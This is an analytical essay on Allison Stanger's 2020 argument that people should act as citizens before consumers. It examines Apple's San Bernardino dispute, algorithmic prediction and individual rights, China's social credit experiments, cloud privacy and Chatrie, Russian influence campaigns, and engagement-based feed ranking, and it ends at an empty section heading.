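# Allison Stanger's "Consumers vs. Citizens in Democracy's Public Sphere" (2020)

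## The essay and its contrast between consumers and citizens

"Consumers vs. Citizens in Democracy's Public Sphere" is a short essay by the American political scientist Allison Stanger. It appeared in 2020 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Stanger thinks the internet has sharpened a conflict between what people want as consumers and what they owe and need as citizens of a democracy. She argues that liberal democracy suffers when what people want as consumers keeps taking priority.

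Stanger teaches at Middlebury College in Vermont and is an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico that studies complex systems. Middlebury College's *Allison Stanger Awarded Berlin Prize* mentions six appearances before Congress and a fellowship at the American Academy in Berlin for 2026–27. Her first degree was in actuarial science and mathematics, and she worked for about a year as a risk analyst at a life insurer before taking a doctorate in political science at Harvard. Actuaries price insurance by sorting customers into risk groups, so she has experience in a field that judges individuals by group statistics, a practice she objects to. TU Wien's profile *Allison Stanger* also lists her as a senior adviser to the Hannah Arendt Humanities Network, and the essay draws much of its philosophy from Arendt.

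Stanger had presented the contrast at a Santa Fe Institute symposium in November 2019. The institute's press published the talk, with an introduction by William Tracy, as Tracy and Stanger's *Consumers vs. Citizens: Social Inequality & Democracy in a Big-Data World*. Stanger opened by calling democracy "a complex adaptive system under global siege." A complex adaptive system has many parts that keep adjusting to one another, which makes the behavior of the whole hard to predict. Tracy highlights two of her examples: authoritarian governments exploiting the openness of Facebook and Google, and predictive software that treats people as consumers instead of citizens. Stanger kept both examples in the essay but dropped the vocabulary of complexity science and removed inequality from the title.

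Stanger argues that the internet has set people's desires as consumers against their duties as citizens, and that a "moral vacuum" has opened because hardly anyone has faced the conflict. In her view, software that finds patterns in groups is at odds with a constitution that protects individuals. People trade personal data for a free service, and neither side has to consider how the trade affects public life. Political debate has moved onto platforms funded by advertising, and private papers have moved onto company servers, where, she says, a corporate promise replaces the constitutional limit on government searches. Companies will not fix these problems by themselves because doing so would reduce their profits, so Stanger gives the responsibility to citizens, government, and the scientists who build the systems. She concludes that anyone who wants a fully human life under liberal democracy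 has to be "a citizen first and a consumer second."

### The terms, and two models of man

Stanger doesn't define her main terms, so readers must infer their meanings from how she uses them. A *citizen* is a person who holds individual rights and takes part in self-government. A *consumer* is a person in the role of buyer or user, who looks for the best deal and often gives up personal data to get it. The *public sphere* is the shared space, physical or online, where people discuss common affairs and form political opinions. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas popularized this last term. He modeled the public sphere on the coffeehouses and newspapers of early modern Europe and thought that commercial interests had later invaded it.

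The citizen in Stanger's essay has two sides, rights and participation, which can diverge. She often writes of "producers/consumers" together, so her contrast is really between citizens and the market as a whole. Producers take priority over citizens when the public lets companies pursue profit without regard to consequences, and consumers do when people trade their data for a better deal. She says that the first happens "unwittingly" and the second "inadvertently." This is an important part of her diagnosis, because it means that nobody chooses the outcome, and each bargain looks harmless to the person who makes it.

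The two roles draw on what Stanger calls two models of man, bourgeois man and citizen man. In her account, Marx and his heirs put the bourgeois at the center of history, in conflict with the worker, so that economic position explains political life. The other model comes from a republican tradition in which she includes Machiavelli, Montaigne, Montesquieu and the American founders. These writers drew on antiquity for their picture of a person whose standing depends on taking part in public affairs, combining the citizen of the Athenian city-state with a Roman idea of the public sphere. From this she infers that broad participation is necessary for both self-government and human flourishing. The claim about flourishing is much more ambitious, since a person could accept that democracies need active citizens and still deny that people must take part in public life to flourish.

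Stanger takes a warning about measurement from Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). Arendt mocked the hope of turning morals into an exact science, and wrote that the trouble with modern theories of behaviorism is "not that they are wrong but that they could ..." Behaviorism explains people by their observable responses and leaves out their reasons. Arendt feared that people might come to live in a way that fits the theory, and that an age that began with a burst of activity might end in passivity. Stanger connects this warning to software that predicts what users will click. She makes less of another part of the book that would have strengthened her argument. Arendt sorts human activity into labor, which keeps the body alive, work, which makes lasting things, and action, which is speaking and acting among others in public. She groups consumption with labor as two halves of the same endless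 cycle. On this scheme, consumers and citizens are engaged in different kinds of activity, and no amount of consumption amounts to citizenship.

Stanger admits that the founders' vision excluded Black people and women from citizenship, but she answers that the same values "evolved over time to include all humans of voting age." This overstates the law, since resident foreigners cannot vote in American national elections. It is still a reasonable defense, because the people who fought for inclusion often appealed to the founders' own principles. The essay does not consider how people without the vote managed to act in public, which they did partly as consumers.

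### Brandeis on the consumer

Stanger takes an early description of the consumer from Louis Brandeis, the lawyer who campaigned against big business and then sat on the Supreme Court for 23 years. According to her, he described the Gilded Age consumer as "servile, self-indulgent, indolent, ignorant," and therefore easily manipulated by advertising and the opposite of the engaged citizen.

In the essay's passage on Brandeis, only the four adjectives are in quotation marks. The rest follows, almost word for word, a remark by Jeffrey Rosen in The New Republic's *Why Brandeis Matters* (2010), where the advertising and the engaged citizen are Rosen's own gloss. Neither Rosen nor the historian Thomas McCraw, who quoted the same four words in *Louis D. Brandeis Reappraised* (1985), cites a letter or speech as their source. In McCraw's account, Brandeis was instead scolding consumers for their complicity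 in the rise of big business. The adjectives are probably genuine, but there is much less evidence that Brandeis foresaw a public softened up by advertising.

The context McCraw gives also affects how well the quotation supports Stanger's argument. Brandeis, he argues, spoke for small producers and shopkeepers, and "was forced to defend high prices as a means of defending small business." McCraw counts this as a plain failure of economic understanding that was certain to leave consumers worse off. Rosen, in The New Republic, concedes that policies such as fixed retail prices did hurt consumers, but replies that Brandeis cared less about efficiency than about greed, recklessness and oligarchy. Their disagreement is a fair example of the conflict Stanger describes, since McCraw judges policies by what shoppers pay and Rosen by who holds power. It also shows that putting citizens first can cost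 consumers money. Stanger adopts Brandeis's low opinion of the consumer without discussing who would bear that cost today, though people who rely on free online services because they cannot afford paid ones are obvious candidates.

### The argument in premises

Stripped of its history, the case for the ranking needs four premises:

1. Every adult in a liberal democracy is both a consumer and a citizen.
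2. The two roles can demand different things of the same person in the same situation.
3. Digital markets reward people for acting as consumers and give them little for acting as citizens.
4. Self-government cannot last unless the citizen's claims come first when the roles conflict.

Probably nobody would dispute that people are both consumers and citizens. One clear case is enough to show that the roles can conflict, and most people can find one in their own lives, such as worrying about a town's empty high street while ordering everything online. The claim about digital markets is empirical, and the essay offers examples for it more than evidence. The argument depends mostly on the claim about self-government, which Stanger supports by citing Arendt and the founders, who belong to a tradition that already accepts it. A liberal who thinks the point of politics is to leave people free to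 pursue their private ends would want a further reason. Such a reader could also fairly ask how often the role of citizen must come first, since Stanger does not say whether it must always do so or only on constitutional questions.

The argument does not depend on the contempt in the Brandeis quotation, because the ranking could be right even if consumers are shrewd, well informed and generous.

### Apple, the FBI and one locked phone

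Stanger's leading example is a legal fight from early 2016. Syed Rizwan Farook was one of two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, on December 2, 2015. The FBI seized his iPhone the next day but could not read it because it was locked with a passcode, and ten wrong guesses could destroy its contents. On February 16 the government obtained a court order requiring Apple to help by writing a version of the phone's operating system without those protections, but Apple refused.

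Stanger reads Apple's refusal as a conflict between the company's profit and the public interest. Apple sells phones worldwide, and foreign customers are unlikely to pay a premium for a device that the American government can open. American citizens, however, have an obvious interest in preventing the next attack.

Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) gives a different reason. Apple argued that the software the FBI wanted would work on other phones too, like a master key to hundreds of millions of locks, and that no one could guarantee it would stay in the right hands. Apple also objected that the government was relying on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general statute on the powers of courts, "rather than asking for legislative action through Congress," and argued that a win would let the government demand surveillance software next. Although the letter's title addresses customers,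 much of its argument is about citizens, invoking democracy, liberty and the safety of "tens of millions of American citizens."

Apple had strong commercial reasons to talk this way, and a public letter is weak evidence of motive. But even if Stanger is right about the motive, Apple's refusal may have served the public, because a firm can make money by protecting something that citizens have a right to. Her own essay lends this some support, since she writes some paragraphs earlier that the surveillance Edward Snowden exposed had violated a right to privacy that all American citizens have. If a citizen is someone who holds rights against the state, then a phone that the state cannot open protects one of those rights, and there were citizens on both sides of the San Bernardino case. Some wanted the investigation to succeed, some wanted the lock to hold, and many probably wanted both, so the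 contrast between consumer and citizen gives no basis for choosing between these aims.

The government's side was also less purely civic than the essay suggests. An inquiry by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018), found that FBI officials had told Congress the truth when they testified that they could not open the phone. It also found that one FBI unit chief had only just begun asking outside vendors for help on the eve of the court filing, including one that he knew was almost 90 percent of the way to a method. He said that the head of the unit responsible for the phone "was definitely not happy" when the case against Apple could no longer go forward. The inquiry began because a senior FBI official had raised concerns, and Just Security's *A Damning Exoneration* quotes her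 suspicion that the unit head was holding back a solution in the hope of "a favorable court ruling against Apple." The inspector general found no evidence that the FBI had such a solution at the time. Still, public agencies have their own interests, and a demand made in the public's name may partly serve them.

The dispute ended without a ruling on whether the state may compel a company to break its own security, because the government bought another way into the phone. The vendor demonstrated its method to FBI leaders on March 20, 2016, and prosecutors told the court the next day. On March 28 they reported that the FBI had read the phone, and asked the judge to vacate the order. The FBI's director later indicated that the tool had cost more than $1.3 million. The government said the phone held information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot. In a separate drug case in Brooklyn,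 a magistrate judge had decided in February that the All Writs Act could not be used to force Apple to unlock a phone, but that decision did not bind other courts.

That outcome suggests that Apple's refusal is poor evidence that profit opposes the public interest. It better supports Stanger's later remark that "nobody elected or appointed Silicon Valley." A question about state power and the privacy of millions depended on a company's engineering choices and a contractor's sale, and Congress had set no rule for either.

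### Earlier versions and Schudson's objection

The contrast between consumers and citizens is older than Stanger's essay. In 1927, John Dewey worried that movies, radio and the motor car were crowding out people's political side. The political theorist Benjamin Barber, quoted in Civic Nebraska's *Citizenship in an age of consumerism*, said that consumers speak a "divisive rhetoric of me" while citizens invent a "common language of we."

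Two American versions of the distinction are closer to Stanger's. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff used it to criticize economists who value nature by what people would pay for it. He described asking his students about a ski resort that Disney had planned for Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have skied there and few would ever have hiked the wilderness, but they thought the project was wrong. Sagoff concluded that people have preferences as consumers and make judgments as citizens, and that adding up the preferences does not produce the judgments. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the distinction to the internet. He argued that a service that shows users exactly what they have chosen may satisfy them as consumers but deprive them as citizens of the unplanned encounters and shared experiences that democratic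 debate requires. Stanger discusses neither writer, but she adds the role of data to the distinction. In her account, consumers are observed in exchange for services, and the observations are used to make predictions about other people.

In *Citizens, Consumers, and the Good Society* (2007), the sociologist Michael Schudson attacks all arguments of this kind. He calls comparing the virtue of the citizen with that of the consumer "a ridiculous exercise on its face," since nearly everyone is both. Part of his case is that people shop for political reasons, as when they buy fair-trade coffee or boycott grapes. From 1765 American colonists signed public lists pledging not to buy British imports, and the historian T. H. Breen, on whom Schudson draws, credits that movement with bringing ordinary people, including women, into public life as never before. The founders' constitution would leave these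 people without a vote, and buying or refusing to buy was the public act open to them. Even consumption with no political purpose can have political effects. Lizabeth Cohen found in her history of Chicago workers that chain stores, films and network radio gave divided ethnic communities a common culture in the 1920s, which helped unions organize them in the 1930s.

The rest of Schudson's case concerns politics. Voters compare candidates by what they would gain and what they would give up. Politicians enjoy winning. The White Citizens' Councils, which fought racial integration, were voluntary civic associations, as was the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. Schudson also rejects Dewey's idea that entertainment lures people away from public duty. He argues that politics is slow, often dull and sometimes frightening, and that people were avoiding it before anyone offered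 them an alternative. He also sees danger in making politics too pure. Between 1890 and 1920, reformers replaced the parades, free drinks and party loyalties of American elections with secret ballots and sober information. Turnout fell from over 70 percent to under 50 by the 1920s, though he grants that the decline had many causes. He proposes making politics more like shopping, with smaller settings where a person's choice visibly counts. Ethan Porter, who wrote *The Consumer Citizen*, similarly suggests in the Democracy Works podcast episode *Citizenship in a consumer world* (2024) that appeals to consumer habits might draw in people who ignore politics.

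The objection that the roles of consumer and citizen overlap is a serious problem for Dewey or Barber, but Stanger can answer it because she ranks the roles without denying the overlap. A shopper who pays extra for fair-trade coffee acts as a citizen by putting a judgment about justice ahead of the wish for a low price, while someone who votes only for a tax cut acts as a consumer. On this reading, "consumer" and "citizen" name two kinds of reason, either of which can guide a purchase or a vote. Stanger herself relies on the overlap when she warns technology companies that their brands suffer when products seem to undermine human values. Her warning has force only if customers sometimes buy, or stop buying, as citizens.

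Schudson accepts most of what this reply depends on. He writes that ordinary consuming involves a small circle of people, whereas in politics the circle one "should be thinking about" extends at least to the boundary of the polity. Politics also raises the question of how to decide together on a just distribution, which shopping does not. By writing "should," Schudson implies a ranking of sorts, because he is specifying which reasons belong to the citizen's role, whether or not people live up to them.

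If the contrast between consumers and citizens is about the reasons people act on, then the volume of online shopping, scrolling and data-sharing does not show that citizenship has declined. Stanger would have to show that digital markets change those reasons, for instance by hiding the public consequences of private transactions or by rewarding whatever keeps a user on the page.

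## Statistical prediction and the rights of individuals

Stanger bases her case against statistical prediction (judging what a person will do from patterns in data about many people) on citizens' rights. She argues that machine learning works on groups, whereas liberal democracy starts from individuals, whose rights a constitution protects. "Bell curves do not matter for human rights," she writes. "Individuals do." She adds that opaque software hides the individual further, and attributes the opacity to trade secrets, specialist expertise and probabilistic design. She concludes that scoring citizens by algorithm "must be illegitimate" in a democracy based on rights.

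Stanger's conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that people have a right not to lose something important because of what others like them have done. She needs this premise because a prediction estimates a fact, while a right limits how others may treat someone, so software can use group data without violating anybody's rights.

An invented example shows why that assumption is attractive. Suppose a lender makes $1,000 loans, earning $100 in interest on each one repaid and losing the full $1,000 on each default. If 20 percent of a group would default, lending to 100 of its members would earn $8,000 and lose $20,000. Refusing the whole group therefore makes commercial sense, even though it denies loans to the 80 people who would have repaid.

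Better data would help some of them. Suppose the lender learns that half the group have held the same job for years, and that only 2 of those 50 would default, compared with 18 of the other 50. It can now lend to the first 50 at a profit of $2,800, but it still turns away 32 people who would have repaid. Cen and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that such exceptions persist because developers usually train and test these systems on averages, and a rule that works well on average can be wrong about a particular person. If the lender knew in advance who the exceptions were, it could correct the rule and would not need a prediction.

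### Schauer's objection

People also judge individuals by the groups they belong to. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer's book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) centers on this point. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he calls generalization "the stock in trade of the insurance industry," where Stanger once worked, and notes that most drivers accept it as a fact of life.

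Schauer's draft chapter *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) discusses a Massachusetts lawsuit over a 1941 accident in which a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road at night. She could not identify the bus, but only one company had a license to run buses on that route. The courts would not let a jury consider her case because they wanted direct evidence and she had offered only a probability. Schauer points out that the same court would almost certainly have let a jury hear Smith say that, in fog and without her glasses, she had glimpsed the company's name on a bus driving away. That testimony could easily be less reliable than the statistics. It would also rest on a generalization, since people recognize a bus by its likeness to buses they have seen before.

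Schauer concludes that statistical and individual judgments differ only in degree, which defeats the simple version of Stanger's contrast between them. A loan officer who trusts an applicant's steady manner is also generalizing from how similar people have behaved, probably from a smaller sample. But Schauer's argument is mostly about accuracy and does not show that every accurate generalization is fair. He acknowledges that people may see a moral duty to judge case by case even where doing so produces more mistakes.

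Stanger could make a better reply by appealing to scale. Cen and Raghavan observe that human employers make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one underrates may impress another. If they all use the same hiring software, they may all reject that applicant for the same bad reason.

### What treating someone as an individual requires

Philosophers have tried to define what people are asking for when they demand to be treated as individuals. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, quotes Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, under which one person treats another as an individual if the treatment takes account of all relevant information reasonably available, "statistical or non-statistical." An algorithm with a full file could meet this standard more easily than a hurried loan officer. The definition should also make Stanger uneasy, because the more data companies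 gather about people, the more information is available to satisfy it. Beeghly objects that someone could fail to treat a cup in a cupboard as an individual in this sense. The cup would have no grounds for complaint, so the definition does not explain why people do.

Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020) that because people shape their own lives, respecting someone as an individual means paying attention to evidence of the choices by which she has defined herself. Such respect never requires ignoring true and relevant facts, including facts about groups. On this view, a lender wrongs an applicant if it judges her by her postal code without reading the ten years of loan repayments in her file. A lender that weighs both may treat her with respect, even if a computer does the weighing. Stanger could defend this kind of claim more easily than a general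 objection to statistics, because it condemns only particular uses of evidence.

Some wrongs have little to do with individual treatment. Beeghly imagines a bigot on a bus who passes a gay rights protest and thinks of the protesters with contempt. He wrongs them even if he has no better information available. Stanger's essay gives a graver example, the Chinese authorities' use of facial recognition to monitor the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Perfectly accurate software would not make this any better, because the wrong lies in singling out a people for surveillance.

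American law is also less purely individual than Stanger suggests. The Supreme Court has said that equal protection and employment discrimination law protect "persons, not groups," as Shin (2016) notes in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups*. But *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a harm that nobody could find by looking at one person. Under COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, Black defendants are at a disadvantage because other Black people have higher arrest rates on average. This can happen even when the data represent the population accurately, and it is very close to Stanger's complaint. Disparate impact, the legal doctrine that addresses this harm, compares a practice's effects on different groups, so bell curves can be important evidence that someone has violated individual rights.

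### Reasons and a right of appeal

An obvious remedy is to give people reasons for a decision and let them appeal. Disclosure would remove the obstacle of trade secrecy, and independent experts could help with technical difficulty, but the models' behavior is harder to explain. Cen and Raghavan note that one additional data point can sometimes change a model's predictions completely, and that a change too small for a person to care about can reverse a decision. An applicant might therefore receive an accurate reason for a refusal but learn little about how to avoid another.

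Appeals help people who have evidence that the lender missed. They do less for the 32 good borrowers in the example, who cannot prove that they would repay a loan they never receive. Cen and Raghavan therefore place the burden on the decision-maker, who should make sure that a person is not an exception before applying a rule that could do them serious harm. How much care this takes depends on how closely the rule fits individuals, how uncertain its result is and how much harm an error would do. One precedent is *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider each offender's character and record.

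This would address most of Stanger's worry about individuals, but it would not settle who may decide what people lose points for. China, for example, has a scoring system that allows appeals.

### China's citizen scores

Relying on an account in *Scientific American*, Stanger wrote that every Chinese citizen would receive a "Citizen Score" that would help determine who got jobs, loans and travel visas. No such national score exists. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* summarizes research that Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas published in 2024. They found a set of separate experiments: blacklists for serious lawbreaking, a state register of financial credit, commercial credit scores, and city schemes that reward and punish conduct. Only 19 of about 330 cities had such a scheme. In March 2025 the central authorities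 issued a guideline with 23 measures, but it still did not create a universal score, according to Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025). As of January 2026, China had not enacted a national social credit law, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

The systems that do exist can be harsh. The state magazine Beijing Review reports that people on the Supreme People's Court's blacklist of defaulters face limits on travel, employment and financial services. Liu and Rona-Tas studied a city of one million that they call Meritown, where every adult starts with 1,000 points and gains or loses them under 389 rules. Top scorers get discounts on heating, and the police monitor people with the lowest grade. Two-thirds of the political offenses involve petitioning local government, which Chinese law allows. Meritown's penalties also seem to conflict with national policy.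 Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, cites a 2019 news report in which China's planning agency said that personal credit points could earn rewards but not be used for punishment.

Meritown is a poor example of what Stanger objects to in machine learning. Its rules add and subtract points for what each resident has done, or what officials say the resident has done, rather than predicting anything from the behavior of similar people. Residents can appeal their scores online, but they have no free election in which to remove the officials who wrote the rules. The case for calling the system illegitimate rests more on the lack of free elections and the penalties for petitioning than on statistics.

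Stanger says that citizen scores and racial profiling "may be legitimate" in the Chinese context, which is hard to reconcile with her appeal to human rights in the next sentence. People have human rights whether or not their government believes in them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Cen and Raghavan quote, attributes equal dignity and rights to "all human beings." Perhaps Stanger means only that such scoring is consistent with a regime that does not put the individual first. But if legitimacy depends on a government's own principles, a democracy that scored its citizens would merely be inconsistent, and it could remove the inconsistency by abandoning its principles. Her argument would be stronger without the concession.

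### Files in the cloud

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. Stanger writes that it protects the contents of a laptop or a desk, but that anyone who uploads material to the cloud, where it is stored on a company's servers, trades this protection for "a corporate guarantee."

Stanger's claim has a basis in the third-party doctrine, but it was already too strong in 2020. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that people could not reasonably expect privacy in certain information they had given to a business, such as bank records and the telephone numbers they dialed. Stanger would be right if courts had applied this doctrine to everything online. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of a customer's emails, though the decision bound federal courts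 in only four states. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine to phone companies' records of where a customer's phone had been. The Court had not ruled on stored files when the essay was published.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) weakened it further. Police in Virginia had no suspect in the robbery of a credit union, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its location records for every phone within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. On June 29, the Court held 6–3 that the police conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they acquired his data.

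The government had argued that Chatrie gave up his privacy when he let Google record his location, but the majority disagreed. Google repeatedly prompted users to turn the feature on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. Google did not disclose in the prompt how often it would record their location or how the government might obtain the records. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In Stanger's terms, people keep their rights as citizens even when they agree, as consumers, to share data with a company.

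*Chatrie* did not directly decide whether the Fourth Amendment protects documents in the cloud, but the Court's official summary compares location records to the emails, documents and photographs on Google's servers, which users reasonably regard as their own. The justices also left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. That question is related to Stanger's concern about groups, because police using a geofence warrant start with a crowd and look for a suspect in it.

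Stanger is right that the Fourth Amendment does not restrain companies, and users still depend partly on corporate decisions. Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020. In July 2025 it began keeping location histories on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. This change protected users almost a year before the Court ruled, but the Fourth Amendment would not stop Google from reversing it.

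### What an algorithm cannot do

Late in the essay, Stanger writes that an algorithm "cannot understand the requirements of the democratic system itself." She could mean that software cannot understand democracy, or that it lacks the authority to make decisions for a democratic public.

The claim about ability is weaker now than it was in 2020. In late 2026, leading AI models can explain what due process requires, apply that explanation to an unfamiliar case and point out where a scheme like Meritown's falls short. It is harder to say whether they understand these things as a person does, and Stanger may still be right that an algorithm cannot "fathom the human experience." But a defense of human judgment that relies on what software cannot do will keep getting weaker as software improves.

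Authority does not depend on ability. A professor of constitutional law may understand a case better than the judge does, but only the judge can pass sentence, because a lawful procedure gave her that power and a higher court can overrule her. A fine based on a speed camera's photograph can be legitimate, even though the camera has no understanding of democracy, if elected lawmakers authorized the camera and the driver can contest the fine in court. An AI model that was better at constitutional law than any judge would still need to be appointed by someone with the right to do so.

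## Advertising, engagement and public debate

Stanger also questions who has authority over public debate, now that so much of it takes place on platforms funded by advertising. In her 2020 essay, she argues that idealistic branding makes it easier for people to trade their data for a free service without thinking. Her examples include Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil," and Apple's decision to call its shops "town squares."

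A platform can profit from an ad no matter who buys it. Stanger calls the global ad market "the greatest challenge," and her main example is Facebook. Before the 2016 election, Russian troll farms, which pay people to post under false identities, bought ads on the platform. Facebook earned money from the ads while American public debate suffered. Stanger says its leaders played down the interference until the press forced them to admit it.

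Facebook disclosed in 2017 that the Russian accounts had spent about $100,000 on ads. Its 2016 revenue was more than $27 billion, so greed for that money is an unlikely motive. More plausibly, Facebook had built an automated system for selling ads to almost anyone and had little reason to pay for checks on the buyers. This fits Stanger's view that these harms happen inadvertently.

The essay does not discuss engagement optimization, the practice of ranking posts by how much attention and activity they will probably attract. Stanger added this to her argument later. Her complaints about foreign advertising and engagement optimization need different remedies, because a platform could turn away every foreign advertiser and still rank posts the same way.

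### Russian posts and deleted accounts

Stanger writes that the Russians and others used Facebook "to increase polarization and help elect Donald Trump." Some of the best evidence on whether they succeeded comes from Twitter. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American users during the 2016 campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their timelines. They estimate that at least 32 million Americans could have seen a post from the Russian accounts. Facebook estimated 126 million potential viewers on its own platform over two years.

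Most people's exposure to Russian posts was slight. One percent of the users in the survey accounted for 70 percent of all exposures. Strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to vote for Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

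Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian influence posts on Twitter and changes in people's opinions, polarization or votes. Because they observed users without running an experiment, they cannot rule out an effect. They also studied only Twitter posts, not Facebook ads or hacking. They warn that the wider campaign may still have damaged faith in American elections.

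Stanger's claim that public debate suffered could be true even if no one changed their mind or their vote. People who argue with a paid foreign employee they believe is a fellow citizen have still been deceived. Advertising explains only part of that deception, because Russian posts on Twitter reached people mainly through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed.

To show the size of the problem, Stanger cites Facebook's announcement in May 2019 that it had deleted more than three billion fake accounts, roughly the combined population of the United States, China and India. The number mostly measures failed spam, so the comparison exaggerates how many impostors take part in public debate. Ortutay (2019), in *Facebook says it removed 3 billion fake accounts in six months*, gives the total as 3.4 billion between October 2018 and March 2019, and reports that Facebook caught nearly all of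 them before they became active. Schultz (2019), in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, explains on Facebook's behalf that one spammer may try to create a million accounts from a single internet address. Facebook's software removes them within minutes, so they add a million to the total without reaching anyone.

The number of fake accounts still active is more informative. Facebook put it at 5 percent of its 2.4 billion monthly users, or about 119 million, up from 3 to 4 percent six months earlier. Some were harmless, since Facebook also counts a personal profile for a pet as fake, but Silverman (2019), in *Facebook Removed 2 Billion Fake Accounts*, reported that thousands were promoting a far-right German party. Neither figure shows how many real users these accounts reached. The 119 million figure is smaller than the one Stanger used, but it would have been a much better example.

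### The dispute with Zuboff

In a short 2022 chapter on Shoshana Zuboff's work, Stanger considers why companies had been free to behave this way. Zuboff, a retired professor at Harvard Business School, had given a famous answer in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which describes an economic order built on collecting data about people and selling predictions of their behavior. Stanger shares much of Zuboff's alarm but objects to the term "surveillance capitalism" because she thinks it blames capitalism for a problem whose real source is "the absence of good governance."

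Stanger's main evidence is China, where a government that is hardly capitalist collects data just as eagerly. This shows that mass surveillance can exist without capitalism, but capitalism could still be to blame for it in the United States. Stanger writes that the big technology companies "myopically optimized for shareholder value at the expense of civic life," which is a complaint about the profit motive. Her position makes most sense if the profit motive pushes companies toward harmful conduct and the lack of rules allows it.

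Stanger also disputes Zuboff's claim, in a 2021 newspaper article, that the companies had carried out an "epistemic coup" by seizing control over who knows what. Stanger replies that coups are intentional and involve the military, whereas technology executives have repeatedly asked for regulation. She adds that companies and governments have often been at odds, as when Facebook and Twitter banned Trump while he was president. These are fair objections to the word "coup," but a company can gain too much control over information without planning to.

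Stanger and Zuboff are closer on governance than Stanger suggests. Zuboff's *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (2019) calls surveillance capitalism "an economic creation" that democracies can revise, restrain or even outlaw. Her *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022) describes it as "what happened when US democracy stood down." Both blame the absence of government, but Zuboff is more willing to abolish the business altogether.

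Stanger and Zuboff disagree more about consent. Stanger writes that "we are choosing to allow companies to commodify our personal data" and points out that users can move to another platform. She allows that courts might one day find that the original consent did not cover a sale to third parties. Zuboff thinks that companies take far more than people knowingly give. The Supreme Court's reasoning about Google's location prompts in *Chatrie* favors Zuboff here, since users had agreed to something they could not properly assess. Stanger's own essay also implies a limit to individual consent. If software judges people by what similar people have done, a person who refuses to share data will still be subject to predictions drawn from those who agreed. "We" can therefore be said to choose this only as a public that elects lawmakers, which makes it a question of governance.

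Stanger restated the conflict between consumers and citizens in a June 2022 interview with Naudet (2022), *Big Tech's Rise to Political Power*. People want free social media as consumers, she said, but it harms them as citizens because it uses their data to manipulate them. She added that the main problem was "neither size nor monopoly" but an advertising model that profits from foreign manipulation. If so, breaking up Facebook would achieve little, because two smaller companies funded by advertising would have the same incentives and might compete even harder for attention. Two years later, though, she complained to Congress that Mark Zuckerberg controlled most of the world's social media. Size may therefore matter too, because it gives one person power over public debate whatever the business model.

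### From data to a ranked feed

Stanger gave a fuller account of the advertising model in April 2024, at a House hearing on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2024), she says that the model "optimizes for engagement," by which she means time spent on the platform. She adds that "humans are most engaged by that which enrages them." The link between the two is the recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. It works roughly as follows:

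1. The platform records what each user clicks on, answers, shares and watches.
2. Software uses these records to estimate how likely a user is to react to each new post.
3. It combines the estimates into a score and puts the posts with the highest scores first.
4. Users who find more to react to tend to stay longer.
5. Longer visits let the platform show more ads, and the new reactions become data for the next round.

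In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of reaction to a tweet, including replying to it and pausing on it for at least two minutes. In a simplified hypothetical example with only two kinds of reaction, two posts discuss a town's budget, and the platform awards one point for a click and ten for a reply.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains where the money goes | 10% | 1% | 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20 |
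| Accuses the council of theft | 8% | 6% | 0.08 × 1 + 0.06 × 10 = 0.68 |

The accusation ranks first, even though people are less likely to click on it. The formula doesn't include anger or accuracy, so this can happen without anyone at the company preferring accusations. The result depends on the weights, and the explanation would rank first if a reply counted for less than 0.4 of a click. A platform can also subtract points for reactions such as "not interested in this tweet." Twitter's published formula weighted such reactions heavily, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Engagement ranking therefore doesn't have to favor hostile posts, and experiments are needed to show whether it does in practice.

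Ranking posts in a feed is also statistical prediction, but any harm it does differs from that of a refused loan. Such harm would come from millions of small choices that together determine which voices people hear. A user who sees the wrong post first loses little, and no author has a right to the top of someone else's feed. Any harm therefore affects citizens more as participants in public debate than as holders of individual rights.

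### Experiments with feeds

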